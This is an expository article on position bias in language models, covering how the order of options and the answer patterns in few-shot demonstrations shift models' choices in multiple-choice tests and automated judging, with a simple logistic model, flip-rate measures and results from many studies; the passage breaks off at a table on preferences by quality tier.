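# Position-based shortcuts in language model decisions: option order and few-shot examples

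## How a language model chooses from a list

Position bias is the tendency of a language model to change its choice from a list when only the order of the options changes. It occurs wherever a model has to pick one item from several, as in multiple-choice tests, which developers use to measure what models know, and automated judging, where a model picks the better of two written answers. The order of the options carries no information in these tasks, so a model that used only their content would choose the same option in every order, but many models do not. One explanation is that they rely partly on a structural heuristic, a rule based on the layout of the prompt rather than the content of the options. The simplest such rule is "take the first one". A further hypothesis is that the solved examples users often include in a prompt to demonstrate a task may strengthen the rule or supply a new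 one.

People show order effects too. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2012) found that candidates listed first in Californian council and school board races win four to five percentage points more often than they would without an order effect. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used data from more than 29,000 local elections with random ballot order and found that all candidates gain from being listed first. The direction of the effect is less settled in surveys. According to Holbrook et al. (2007), some studies found primacy (respondents favour earlier options), some found recency (they favour later ones), and some found neither.

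### From scores to an answer letter

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens, in which scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder, the part of the program that selects a token, appends its choice to the text, and the computation starts again for the next token.

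The decoder can either take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before the softmax, so raising the temperature narrows the gaps between scores and makes the draw more random. In the toy case, the leading token's probability falls from 0.869 at temperature 0.5 to 0.453 at temperature 2. "Temperature 0" is a convention, since the scores can't be divided by zero. Programs that offer it usually switch to greedy or nearly greedy decoding, as Hydari and Iqbal explain.

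Random sampling can change a model's answer even when the options stay in the same order, and this can be mistaken for an effect of order. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, therefore set the temperature to 0, and Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, take the most probable letter from the open models they test. Commercial models can give different answers even to an identical prompt. When Ok and colleagues sent gpt-6-luna the same questions twice with the options in the same order, 17% of its answers changed, compared with 21% when they reordered the options.

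A multiple-choice prompt typically ends with a cue such as "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. Researchers compare the probabilities of the valid letters and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Some first rescale these probabilities to sum to one, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does, which removes whatever probability the model gave to spaces, punctuation or the opening words of a sentence. This method takes little compute and mostly works, but it can record the wrong answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which would be counted as A. Researchers can instead let the model write its whole reply and search the text for the final answer. They have to do this when the model produces a chain of thought,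 meaning that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### What can move in a prompt

The solved examples in a prompt are called demonstrations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, established the terms for prompts with different numbers of them: a zero-shot prompt has an instruction or a question but no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has several. The paper's few-shot prompts typically had between 10 and 100 demonstrations, while five is common in research on position. Demonstrations do not change the model's weights (its learned parameters). The model only processes them as text along with the question.

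Here is a short few-shot prompt. The two demonstrations are made up, and the last question comes from ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions.

```
Question: Which planet is nearest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer: B

Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. helium
Answer: B

Question: Which type of energy does a radiator give off?
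A. solar
B. electrical
C. heat
D. light
Answer:
```

The right answer is C, but in both demonstrations the right answer is second in the list. This kind of regularity is called an answer-position pattern. A model that chooses by content will answer C, one that always takes the first option will answer A, and one that copies the pattern will answer B.

Ok and colleagues gave the radiator question, without demonstrations, to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. The model answered A all four times, so it was right only when "heat" came first. With the options in the order printed above, it gave "solar" a probability of 0.56 and "heat" 0.44. With "light" first, it gave "light" 0.68 and "heat" 0.32. The right answer was never far behind, which matters for interpreting the mistake.

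Nearly everything in the prompt can move without a change of meaning:

- The options of each question can stand in any of 24 orders, provided that the letter after "Answer:" in a demonstration follows its option.
- The labels can change, from A–D to 1–4, say, or to the same letters out of sequence.
- The two demonstrations can trade places.
- The block of demonstrations can move as a whole. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, compare four places for it: the start and the end of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), and the start and the end of the user's message itself. In the last case the examples come after the question.

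Even with the labels fixed, this small prompt has 24 × 24 × 24 × 2 × 4 = 110,592 versions, and "heat" is the right answer in all of them.

### How to count the effect

Strictly, position bias is a change in a model's choices caused by moving the same content to another position in the list. Label bias is a preference for an option's name, such as "A" or "1", regardless of its position. In an ordinary list, label and position go together because A always comes first. Phi-3-mini's four A's could therefore come from either bias, and only a list with its letters out of order would distinguish them.

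The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes when only the arrangement changes. Answers are compared by content, not letter, so Phi-3-mini's steady "A" counts as a flip because it referred to a different option each time. The flip rate also depends on how many arrangements the researchers try. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compares the original order with one shuffled order, whereas Ok and colleagues count an item as flipping if its answer changes anywhere in a full set of rotations. A model has more chances to flip when more orders are tested, so flip rates from two papers are comparable only if the designs match.

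Li and colleagues put the correct option in slot A for every question of MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, and then did the same for B, C and D. The accuracy spread is the difference between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies. The small model Qwen3-1.7B, answering directly and without demonstrations, had a spread of 15.3 percentage points.

A small spread is weak evidence that a model's individual answers are stable, because a model can flip on every item and still have no spread. Suppose a test has two questions with two options each, and the model always picks the first option on one question and the second option on the other. Both items flip, yet accuracy is 50% whichever slot holds the right answer. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found something close to this in a Llama model. Under two ways of asking, the model flipped on 55% and 53% of items, too small a difference to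 be meaningful, while the standard deviation of its accuracy across slots fell from 5.56 to 0.81. A large spread, however, does guarantee many flips. Ok and colleagues prove that, over a full set of rotations, the spread is never larger than the flip rate, because an item that keeps its answer throughout is either right every time or wrong every time.

### A simple model of the choice

Take a choice between two options, a and b. With only two scores to compare, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between them, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Now suppose that the difference has one part due to content and another due to the slot:

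P(a chosen when first) = s(k·d + p)

P(a chosen when second) = s(k·d − p)

Here d is how much better the model rates a than b, k is how strongly content counts, and p is the pull towards the first slot, or towards the second if p is negative. When the model is confidently mistaken, d is large and favours the wrong option. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both use an equation of this form for models that act as judges. *DIAL* traces it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 statistical model of paired comparisons.

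With p = 1 the model gives these values:

| k·d | P(a chosen when first) | P(a chosen when second) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

The pull is the same in every row, but its effect on the probability varies because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. The pull moves the probability by 46 points when the options are equal and by 10 when a is clearly better. A smaller effect on easy questions therefore does not show that the pull is weaker.

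Under greedy decoding, the model picks a whenever the probability of a exceeds one half, so swapping the two options changes the answer exactly when k·d lies between −p and p. The flip rate is therefore the share of items in that band. At p = 1, the first two rows of the table flip and the last two do not. Temperature divides k·d and p alike, so it changes the probabilities but not which items fall inside the band.

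The choice flips in two rows, for different reasons. At k·d = 0, the model has no preference, so the slot only breaks a tie. At k·d = 0.5, the model prefers a but doesn't choose it when a comes second. This preference distortion is more troubling than tie-breaking because the choice doesn't reflect what the model would have picked on content.

In practice, p can be well above 1. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a p of about 2.2. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments when shown the same pairs of responses in both orders. If the two responses were equally good, a 99% preference would require a p of about 4.6.

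The equations are simplified. A longer list needs a separate pull for each slot, the pull may differ from one question to the next, and p combines the effects of slot and label. But the equations are precise enough to express what researchers disagree about.

### Three views, and a hypothesis about examples

If models decide by position, then p is large compared with the usual size of k·d, and position overrides real preferences on many questions. A rival view is that p is small and matters only when d is near zero. *Consider, Then Choose* reports that a new order mostly moves the answer among the few options that the model already ranks highest, which fits the rival view. But a large p would also change answers mostly among close competitors. The two views differ on how large d can be before position stops changing the answer.

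A better model might flip less because its p is smaller, or because its k is larger and content counts for more against the same pull. A more hopeful view is that p shrinks as models get larger or reason before answering, which they do at greatest length in what developers call a thinking mode. If only k grows, two options that the model rates as exactly equal would still split 73 to 27 at p = 1, so the weakness would remain wherever a choice is close.

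The demonstration hypothesis is the claim that examples change p. In the radiator prompt, two examples with the right answer in slot B would make the model favour that slot more. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, describes this effect for letters. When "A" is frequent in the demonstrations, models lean towards "A" even where "B" is correct. Demonstrations could also make the task clearer, which raises k, while strengthening the preference for a slot. Average accuracy might then go up even though the answers depended more on the layout.

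## The case that models decide by position

The argument that models decide partly by position has five steps:

1. The options have the same content in every order.
2. The model's answer changes when the order changes.
3. So something other than content settled at least one of the answers.
4. This happens often, with many models and in many kinds of task.
5. So a positional rule is part of how models decide.

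The starting point fails only for options that refer to other options, such as "both A and C", because their meaning changes when the options are reordered. The later steps of the argument need more care.

### Separating order from chance

Models change some answers at random. As noted earlier, gpt-6-luna changed almost as many answers on a repeated prompt as on a reordered one, so its flips are weak evidence of an order effect. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, using Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each choice instead of writing text. When Jev received the same 493 pairs again, it changed its choice in 1.4% of them. Swapping the two options reversed its choice in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, well beyond what random variation can explain.

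Even without noise, an answer that changes when the options are reordered shows only that content alone did not determine the model's choice. A model might use content to discard two of four options and position to choose between the remaining two.

### How often order decides

Some of the highest figures for position bias come from older models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. In the 27 runs with records of how often the model chose the first text, the rate ranged from 0.109, when GPT-3.5 chose between film summaries, to 0.923, when Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions. In the median run, the model picked the same position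 both times on 40% of the items, and this share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs.

The experiment used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three open-weight models, Qwen2.5 72B, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 70B. All five were released by the end of 2024. Some of the 40% is due to chance, because a model choosing at random between the two slots would pick the same slot twice on half the items. But random choice would not produce first-choice rates as extreme as 0.109 or 0.923. The rates were not always stable, and two runs of GPT-3.5 on the same film task on the same day gave 0.11 and 0.49.

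Newer models still show the effect. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models judge 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that AI shopping agents had large position effects, and that these effects varied by model.

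Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on pairs of résumés in which they had made one stronger, for instance by deleting a required qualification from the other. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win in that order, but the models could also declare a tie, which may account for part of the shortfall. If the conclusion is right, position overrode real differences in quality.

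Position bias looks milder in other results. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, 12 of 15 models chose the first of two options between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three chose the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), human participants choosing from a list favoured early positions far more than most models did.

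But many answers can flip even when a model chooses the first slot half the time. An item that keeps its answer after a swap adds one first-slot choice and one second-slot choice, so only flipped items can move the first-choice rate away from one half. If f is the share of first-slot choices over both orders, the flip rate must be at least |2f − 1|. A first-choice rate of 58% therefore means that at least 16% of items flipped, while a rate of 50% is compatible with any flip rate. In one of Jev's two studies, the average bias towards either slot was close to zero, yet 8.5% of pairs flipped.

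### Options without the question

A model's preference for an option position is easier to see when the question is hidden. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models only the options from four-option questions in Ukraine's examination for appellate judges and asked them to name the one most likely to be correct. Ovcharov was mainly interested in options whose wording reveals whether they are correct. For example, a wrong option may state a deadline that appears in no law, so a model that knows the law can sometimes find the right option without seeing the question.

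A slot preference can look like this skill. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.292 without the questions, above the 0.250 expected from guessing, but it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the correct answer in 29% of the items. To calculate the score each model's slot preference would produce alone, Ovcharov multiplied the share of the model's answers in each slot by the share of correct answers in that slot, then added the four products. For Llama 3.1 8B the result is 0.287, so slot preference can account for nearly all of its score.

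A second test needs no such correction. Ovcharov took 400 items and, with the question still hidden, put the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignores content and picks slot j with probability q_j, its accuracy when the correct answer is in slot j is also q_j. The four probabilities sum to one, so the mean of the four accuracies is 0.250 however strongly the model favors some slots, and a higher mean has to come from the content of the options.

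| Model | Highest minus lowest accuracy | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.180 | 1.085 | 0.271 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.528 | 1.427 | 0.357 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.085 | 2.009 | 0.502 |

Sonnet 4.6 chose the last slot 45% of the time and the first slot 7.7%. Its accuracy was 0.122 when the correct answer came first and 0.650 when it came last. Both accuracies are higher than the corresponding slot shares, so the model used both content and position. GPT-5.6 inferred the most from the options and had almost no slot preference. Amazon's Nova Pro had a moderate preference, and its mean accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Inferring answers from the options is therefore separate from preferring a slot, and a high score without the question does not by itself indicate position bias.

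Ovcharov also changed the labels from Latin letters to Cyrillic letters and to digits. Sonnet 4.6 chose the first slot 9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of the time with the three label sets, so its bias against that slot did not depend on the letter A. Its bias towards the last slot varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0%. Ovcharov concludes that the bias is mainly positional and depends less on the label. But all three sets were in their usual order, so a bias against the first symbol of any sequence would give the same result.

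Different models favoured different positions. On the full set of 8,128 items, in their published order, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose B 59% of the time, while Ministral 8B chose C 45% of the time and A only 2%. If these models follow a positional rule, it is not simply to choose the first option.

These results show a default, so they are hard to use as evidence about ordinary decisions. Without the question, the model has little content to go on. In the equations of the previous section, k·d shrinks towards zero, and even a small pull p then decides many items. With the question restored, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.738 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.957 on the same 400 items, scores that a preference for certain slots could not produce. Ovcharov moved the correct answer through the slots only while the question was hidden, so it is unknown how much of Sonnet's preference remains when the question is shown.

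A model with no visible default can still respond to order when it has real content to compare. GPT-OSS-120B spread its blind answers almost evenly over Ovcharov's four slots, at 24% to 26% each, but it was among the models that favoured the second résumé in Roy and colleagues' test.

### When a model notices the flaw and still changes its mind

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested models that could see all the content. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one planted flaw, such as leaked test data or an unfair comparison. A typical design was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. For each of 1,858 pairs, models read both versions and chose the sounder one, once in each order.

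Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. It was right in exactly one order on 871 pairs, or 47%, compared with about 14% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models in the test, was right in both orders on 77.9% of pairs. The researchers had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders, so on an unfiltered set of designs, accuracy would probably be higher and the share of pairs solved in only one order lower. Most models also gave only one answer per order, so some of the inconsistency is due to chance. But chance should not produce a preference for one position, and models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound design came first, which means they chose the first design both times.

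The reasoning behind one-order successes usually identifies the planted flaw, even though the pattern looks like a model taking the first design and sometimes being right by luck. Ebadian and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 4.7, a description of each flaw and the reasoning behind each one-order success, to check whether the reasoning identified the flaw and correctly explained why it mattered. It did both in 92.0% of cases for Opus 4.6 and 85.5% across all 19 models in the audit, with a low of 73.5% for MiniMax M2.5. A model that took the first design without comparing the two would rarely find a small edit in a long text.

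The audit covered only the order in which the model was right, so it doesn't show what happened in the other order. Among the errors that Ebadian and colleagues examined, one model called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag when the sound design came first, then praised the same exclusion when the flawed design came first. In such cases the model picks up the relevant detail in both orders, but the order changes how it weighs that detail. The written reasons may not have caused the choice, since a model already inclined toward the first design could produce reasons that fit. Either way, the order effect works through the model's reading of the content or at least occurs alongside it.

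Even on pairs they solved in both orders, several models reported lower confidence and reasoned longer when the sound design came second. This pattern was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5, and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For several models, the reasoning was longer even when reported confidence did not change. Flip rates do not capture these effects because they count only the cases in which order changes the answer.

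Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first may distort how a model judges the sound one. If so, the model need not have a fixed bias towards one position. The order would instead change d, the model's estimate of how much better one option is, whereas the simple equations use the same d for both orders.

### From an effect to a rule

A few models choose almost entirely by position. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, with prices and other details that varied from task to task, and showed every task in both orders. Five models chose the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time: Llama 3.2 1B (every time), Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. When Kireyev raised the temperature to 0.7, four of the five still chose the first hotel at least 89% of the time.

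Llama 3.1 8B provides the strongest support for a general rule, because it chooses by position in unrelated tasks. It answered A to 92% of Ovcharov's legal items. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, also found that position drove its recommendations between products labelled "Left" and "Right", and they excluded it from their comparisons between models. However, all five of Kireyev's locked models are small and open-weight.

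Kireyev classes the other 23 models as engaged because they chose the first hotel between 15% and 85% of the time. This range is generous enough to include models whose choices depend heavily on order. The Qwen3 models in it chose the first hotel only about 20% of the time, so by the bound given above, order decides at least 60% of their pairs, although they are also sensitive to price and quality. The larger Gemma 3 models instead favored the first hotel, choosing it up to 66% of the time.

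Stronger models can also take whatever comes first when options arrive one after another. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI assistants bought services from competing businesses in a simulated market. When the businesses were identical, their order in the search results had a modest effect. But every model favoured the first proposal it received, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time without waiting for another. Accepting a proposal without waiting ends the search early, which is different from preferring one of several options the model has already read.

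For most other models, the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what they are comparing, and a fixed rule would not predict that. Jev leaned towards the second option in one study and had almost no average lean in the other. In Żatuchin's data, option order decided 72% of items when Llama 3.1 70B compared its own product descriptions with human ones, but 26% when it compared other models' descriptions with human ones.

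The most direct test is to offer identical options, because differences in content then can't explain the choice. *Maya a1* (2026) gave small decision models several options with the same description and measured the probability of each slot. The probabilities were unequal, and in one case the most likely slot was 4.9 times as probable as the least likely. The paper concludes that flip rates reflect both a preference for a slot regardless of content and an interaction between the slot and the content in it.

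An earlier study, *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024), suggests why a shortcut might appear in some decisions and not in others. It tested PaLM 2, Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old, on arithmetic word problems that required selecting the relevant statements one at a time. On artificial problems, GPT-3.5 used an irrelevant statement 49% of the time when it came at the beginning and 21% of the time when it was placed randomly and matched none of the shortcuts under study, while GPT-4 used neither kind of statement.

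In the main experiment, Aoki and colleagues gave the model the correct steps up to a certain point, then counted how often it continued with a useful statement or with a distractor. The distractors were attractive because of their position or because they shared a name with the question. Models chose distractors more often early in a problem, when many steps remained, than near the answer. The trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Selecting a premise is a different task from selecting an answer, but the finding is consistent with models falling back on shortcuts when they cannot work out what the content implies.

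Models may also rely more on position when the options are close in value. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Qwen 3 14B picked the same position in both orders on 39% of pairs when the two options were equally valuable, but never when one was clearly better.

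## The case that position settles only close calls

The rival view is that models choose by content and use position only to break ties. This would do little harm, since a model with no preference between two options loses nothing by always taking the first. It would do more harm if the close calls include weak preferences that position overrides.

### Order matters less as preferences get stronger

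In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster asked seven open-weight models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. In some pairs, one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. In others, the portfolio with the higher return was also riskier. In a third set, the two portfolios were equally good according to the preferences Buchanan and Foster had estimated for that model. Each model was given 180 pairs of each kind, in both orders.

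| Kind of pair | Same slot chosen in both orders | Average size of k·d |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both counts | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal estimated value | 42% | 1.8 |

The last column is calculated from the models' raw scores for the letters A and B. In the two-option equations, k·d stands for content and p for the pull of the slot. The score for A minus the score for B is k·d + p in one order and −k·d + p in the other, so half the difference between these gaps is k·d and half their sum is p. Qwen 3 14B had the largest average pull of the seven models, about 1.4 on the main set of trade-off pairs. That is too small to overcome a content difference of 6.1, which explains why position never decided a choice when one portfolio was plainly better.

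Buchanan and Foster conclude that the bias has no economic consequence because models show it only when the portfolios are identical. The 14% they report does not fit that conclusion, because the portfolios in those pairs differed in return and risk. An investor who relied on the model would have received a different portfolio if the prompt had listed the two in the opposite order.

Longer lists show a similar pattern. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Qwen3-8B scored 20 options independently of their order. Its top three options together held 99.9% of the probability on 83% of the questions in one dataset and 93% in another. Reordering the list changed the answer more often when the model was less certain of its top option. It also changed the answer more often when the list was longer, which the paper attributes to the model being less certain when it has more options.

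### Raising uncertainty step by step

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied the difficulty of the choice directly. They started from 7,609 Italian reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage that contains the answer, and had Gemini 2 write a plausible wrong answer to each. In the low-uncertainty version, models saw the passage, the question and both answers. The medium-uncertainty version left out the passage. The high-uncertainty version also replaced both answers with irrelevant ones, so neither was right.

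Labruna and colleagues also used two datasets of human judgments. WebGPT contains pairs of answers to the same question, and people rated one answer in each pair higher. Winning Arguments contains pairs of similar replies from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and one reply in each pair persuaded the user. The models saw the two replies but not the post that prompted them.

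The study measures position bias in two ways. Position Consistency is the share of pairs in which the model picks the same answer in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. Preference Fairness measures how strongly the model favours one slot, and despite its name a higher value means more bias. It combines the numbers of first-slot and second-slot choices, using weights based on how often the better answer was in each slot. Because each pair appears once in each order, the weights are equal and the score's absolute value reduces to |2f − 1|, where f is the share of first-slot choices. This is the lower bound on the flip rate given in the previous section, so a model can score 0 and still flip often.

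The table gives each model's accuracy with the better answer first minus its accuracy with the better answer second, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured the first slot. In the high-uncertainty version, both answers are irrelevant, and the "better" one is whichever the researchers designated as the target.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
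| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 | +46.5 | −34.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 | +17.3 | −52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 | +30.1 | −48.7 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 | −4.7 | −29.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 | +28.3 | −64.2 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 3.1 | 15.1 | 35.1 | 25.4 | 45.9 |

With the passage present, order made little difference to any model except Llama. The average gap grew about fivefold without the passage and more than doubled again when neither answer made sense. Labruna and colleagues call this growth exponential, but three conditions without a numerical scale of uncertainty can't show whether it is.

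Some of the growth may have other causes. The prompts for the medium and high versions told models to pick the more plausible answer even if neither seemed correct, which the low version did not need. Models also gave more invalid replies as uncertainty rose. In the medium version, Llama gave 507 invalid replies when the right answer came first and 2,026 when it came second. If these counted as errors, they account for about 20 points of its 37-point gap. In the high version, its invalid replies were nearly equal in the two orders, so they can't explain the 54-point gap.

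In Winning Arguments, every model favoured the second reply. Phi-4 was right 82% of the time when the persuasive reply came second and 18% when it came first. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online discussions that a strong argument often follows a weaker one to rebut it. If so, the models use order as a clue about quality, not only to break ties.

Leaving out the passage makes d smaller but does not show whether d reaches zero. Gemini 1.5 still averaged 69% accuracy over the two orders in the medium version. It may have strongly favored the correct answer on some questions and used position only for the rest, or it may have had weak preferences on many questions, with position overriding some of them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

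### An even split can hide a preference

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of value systems in language models, proposes that models have learned to use position to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. If a model always answers "A", averaging over the two orders gives each option 50%, which is how a statistical model of preferences represents indifference. The researchers compared such statistical models with and without this averaging and took the result as strong evidence for their proposal.

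But averaging produces an even split whether or not the model has a preference that the slot overrides. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 4.8. On one dilemma, the model answered B in all 20 trials with the sides in one order and in all 20 with the sides swapped, so each side received half of its choices. A model that found the two sides equally compelling would produce the same even split.

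A weaker position effect can also make a preference look smaller than it is. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tested whether models favour text written by other models, gives a hypothetical example. A model takes the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining 20% it picks the model-written text nine times out of ten. Averaged over both orders, it picks the model-written text in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of cases, although its preference without the position effect could be as high as 90%.

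### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, devised a test to separate hidden preferences from true indifference. They ask a model to choose between a and b many times, using both orders equally often, once at temperature 0 and once at temperature 1. The share of choices that go to a then determines the kind of preference:

| Preference | Share of a at temperature 0 | Share of a at temperature 1 |
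|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | about 1 | above 0.5 |
| Fragile preference for a | about 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Indifference | about 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a model at temperature 0 chooses option a half the time across both orders, it is choosing the same position in each order. If the same model chooses a more than half the time at temperature 1, it prefers a, and every choice of b at temperature 0 was a preference distortion.

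Yin and colleagues explain the idea with made-up numbers. A model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model picks a when a comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b comes first (5.3 against 5). Because it always takes the first option, it appears to be indifferent between the two.

Suppose temperature 1 adds uniform random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's total. In the order (a, b), a wins if 5.2 plus the noise is at least 5.1, so the noise must be at least −0.1. That covers 0.5 of a range 0.8 wide, a probability of 0.625. In the order (b, a), b wins if the noise is at least −0.3, which covers 0.7 of the range, a probability of 0.875. The first option is still more likely to win in either order, but b wins more often from first place than a does. Averaged over both orders, b wins (0.375 + 0.875)/2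 = 62.5% of the time, a preference that did not show at temperature 0.

Real sampling works similarly. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token from the softmax is equivalent to adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to every score and taking the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, rather than a uniform one. The example's logic still holds. In the two-option equations, a's average share over both orders is above one half exactly when k·d is positive, whatever the value of p.

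### What the test found

Yin and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. One task was to choose a colour for a child's room, and the other was to choose the stronger of two résumés. The options in each task were divided into four quality tiers, from Ideal to Harsh for colours and from Best to Weak for résumés. For GPT-4o-mini, the Ideal colours included Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and the Harsh ones included Onyx and Obsidian. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, which covered four professions. To check the tiers, they confirmed that models were more likely to choose an option from a higher tier than one from the tier just below it.

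Three models and four tiers gave twelve pairs of colours. At temperature 0, models chose the same position at least 98% of the time on all twelve. Yin and colleagues had picked pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so this figure does not show how often order decides in general. At temperature 1, over 600 choices per pair, most of them new, one colour won significantly more than half the time in eight of the twelve pairs. In those eight, order had been hiding a preference. The other four pairs may be true ties or may have preferences too small for 600 choices to detect.

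Testing twelve pairs at the usual 5% threshold would occasionally produce a false positive. After a standard correction that divides the threshold by the number of tests, five of the eight colour preferences remain significant, and three are overwhelming. For résumés, Yin and colleagues found significant preferences in five of twelve pairs, and four remain significant after the same correction. The largest was Llama 3 8B's 66% preference for one of two Mediocre résumés.

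The averages understate some of these preferences. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time, but at temperature 1 it also picked the second colour in about 80% of trials. If both figures hold for the same choices, it chose Pale Linen 34% of the time when it came first and 94% when it came second. The two-option equations give a k·d of about 1.0 and a p of about −1.7. Without the pull toward the second position, the model would choose Pale Linen about 74% of the time. At temperature 0, Haiku chose whichever colour came second because that pull was stronger than its preference for Pale Linen.

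Choices at temperature 1 may not always reveal a preference. The calculation assumes that the slot helps both options equally. If coming second helps Pale Linen more than it helps Oyster, Pale Linen can win most trials even when d is zero. The test also can't show why a model favours an answer. The model had to reply with the name of a colour, and one name may be a more natural reply even if the model doesn't rate that colour higher. Both possibilities weaken the inference from an uneven share to a suppressed judgment about quality, though neither restores the simple account in which a fixed rule settles a tie.

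### A pull that changes direction

A larger problem for a simple tie-breaking rule is that the slot models favoured in the same experiments depended on how good the options were. The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1, from the best tier to the worst. Yin and colleagues added Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, as a check and tested it only on the colours.

| Model | Colours, best to worst | Résumés, best to worst |
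|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98%, 89%, 31%, 21% | 100%, 23%, 3%, 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73%, 15%, 20%, 15% | 63%, 11%, 1%, 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72%, 86%, 60%, 16% | 82%, 83%, 8%, 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91%, 16%, 4%, 2% | – |

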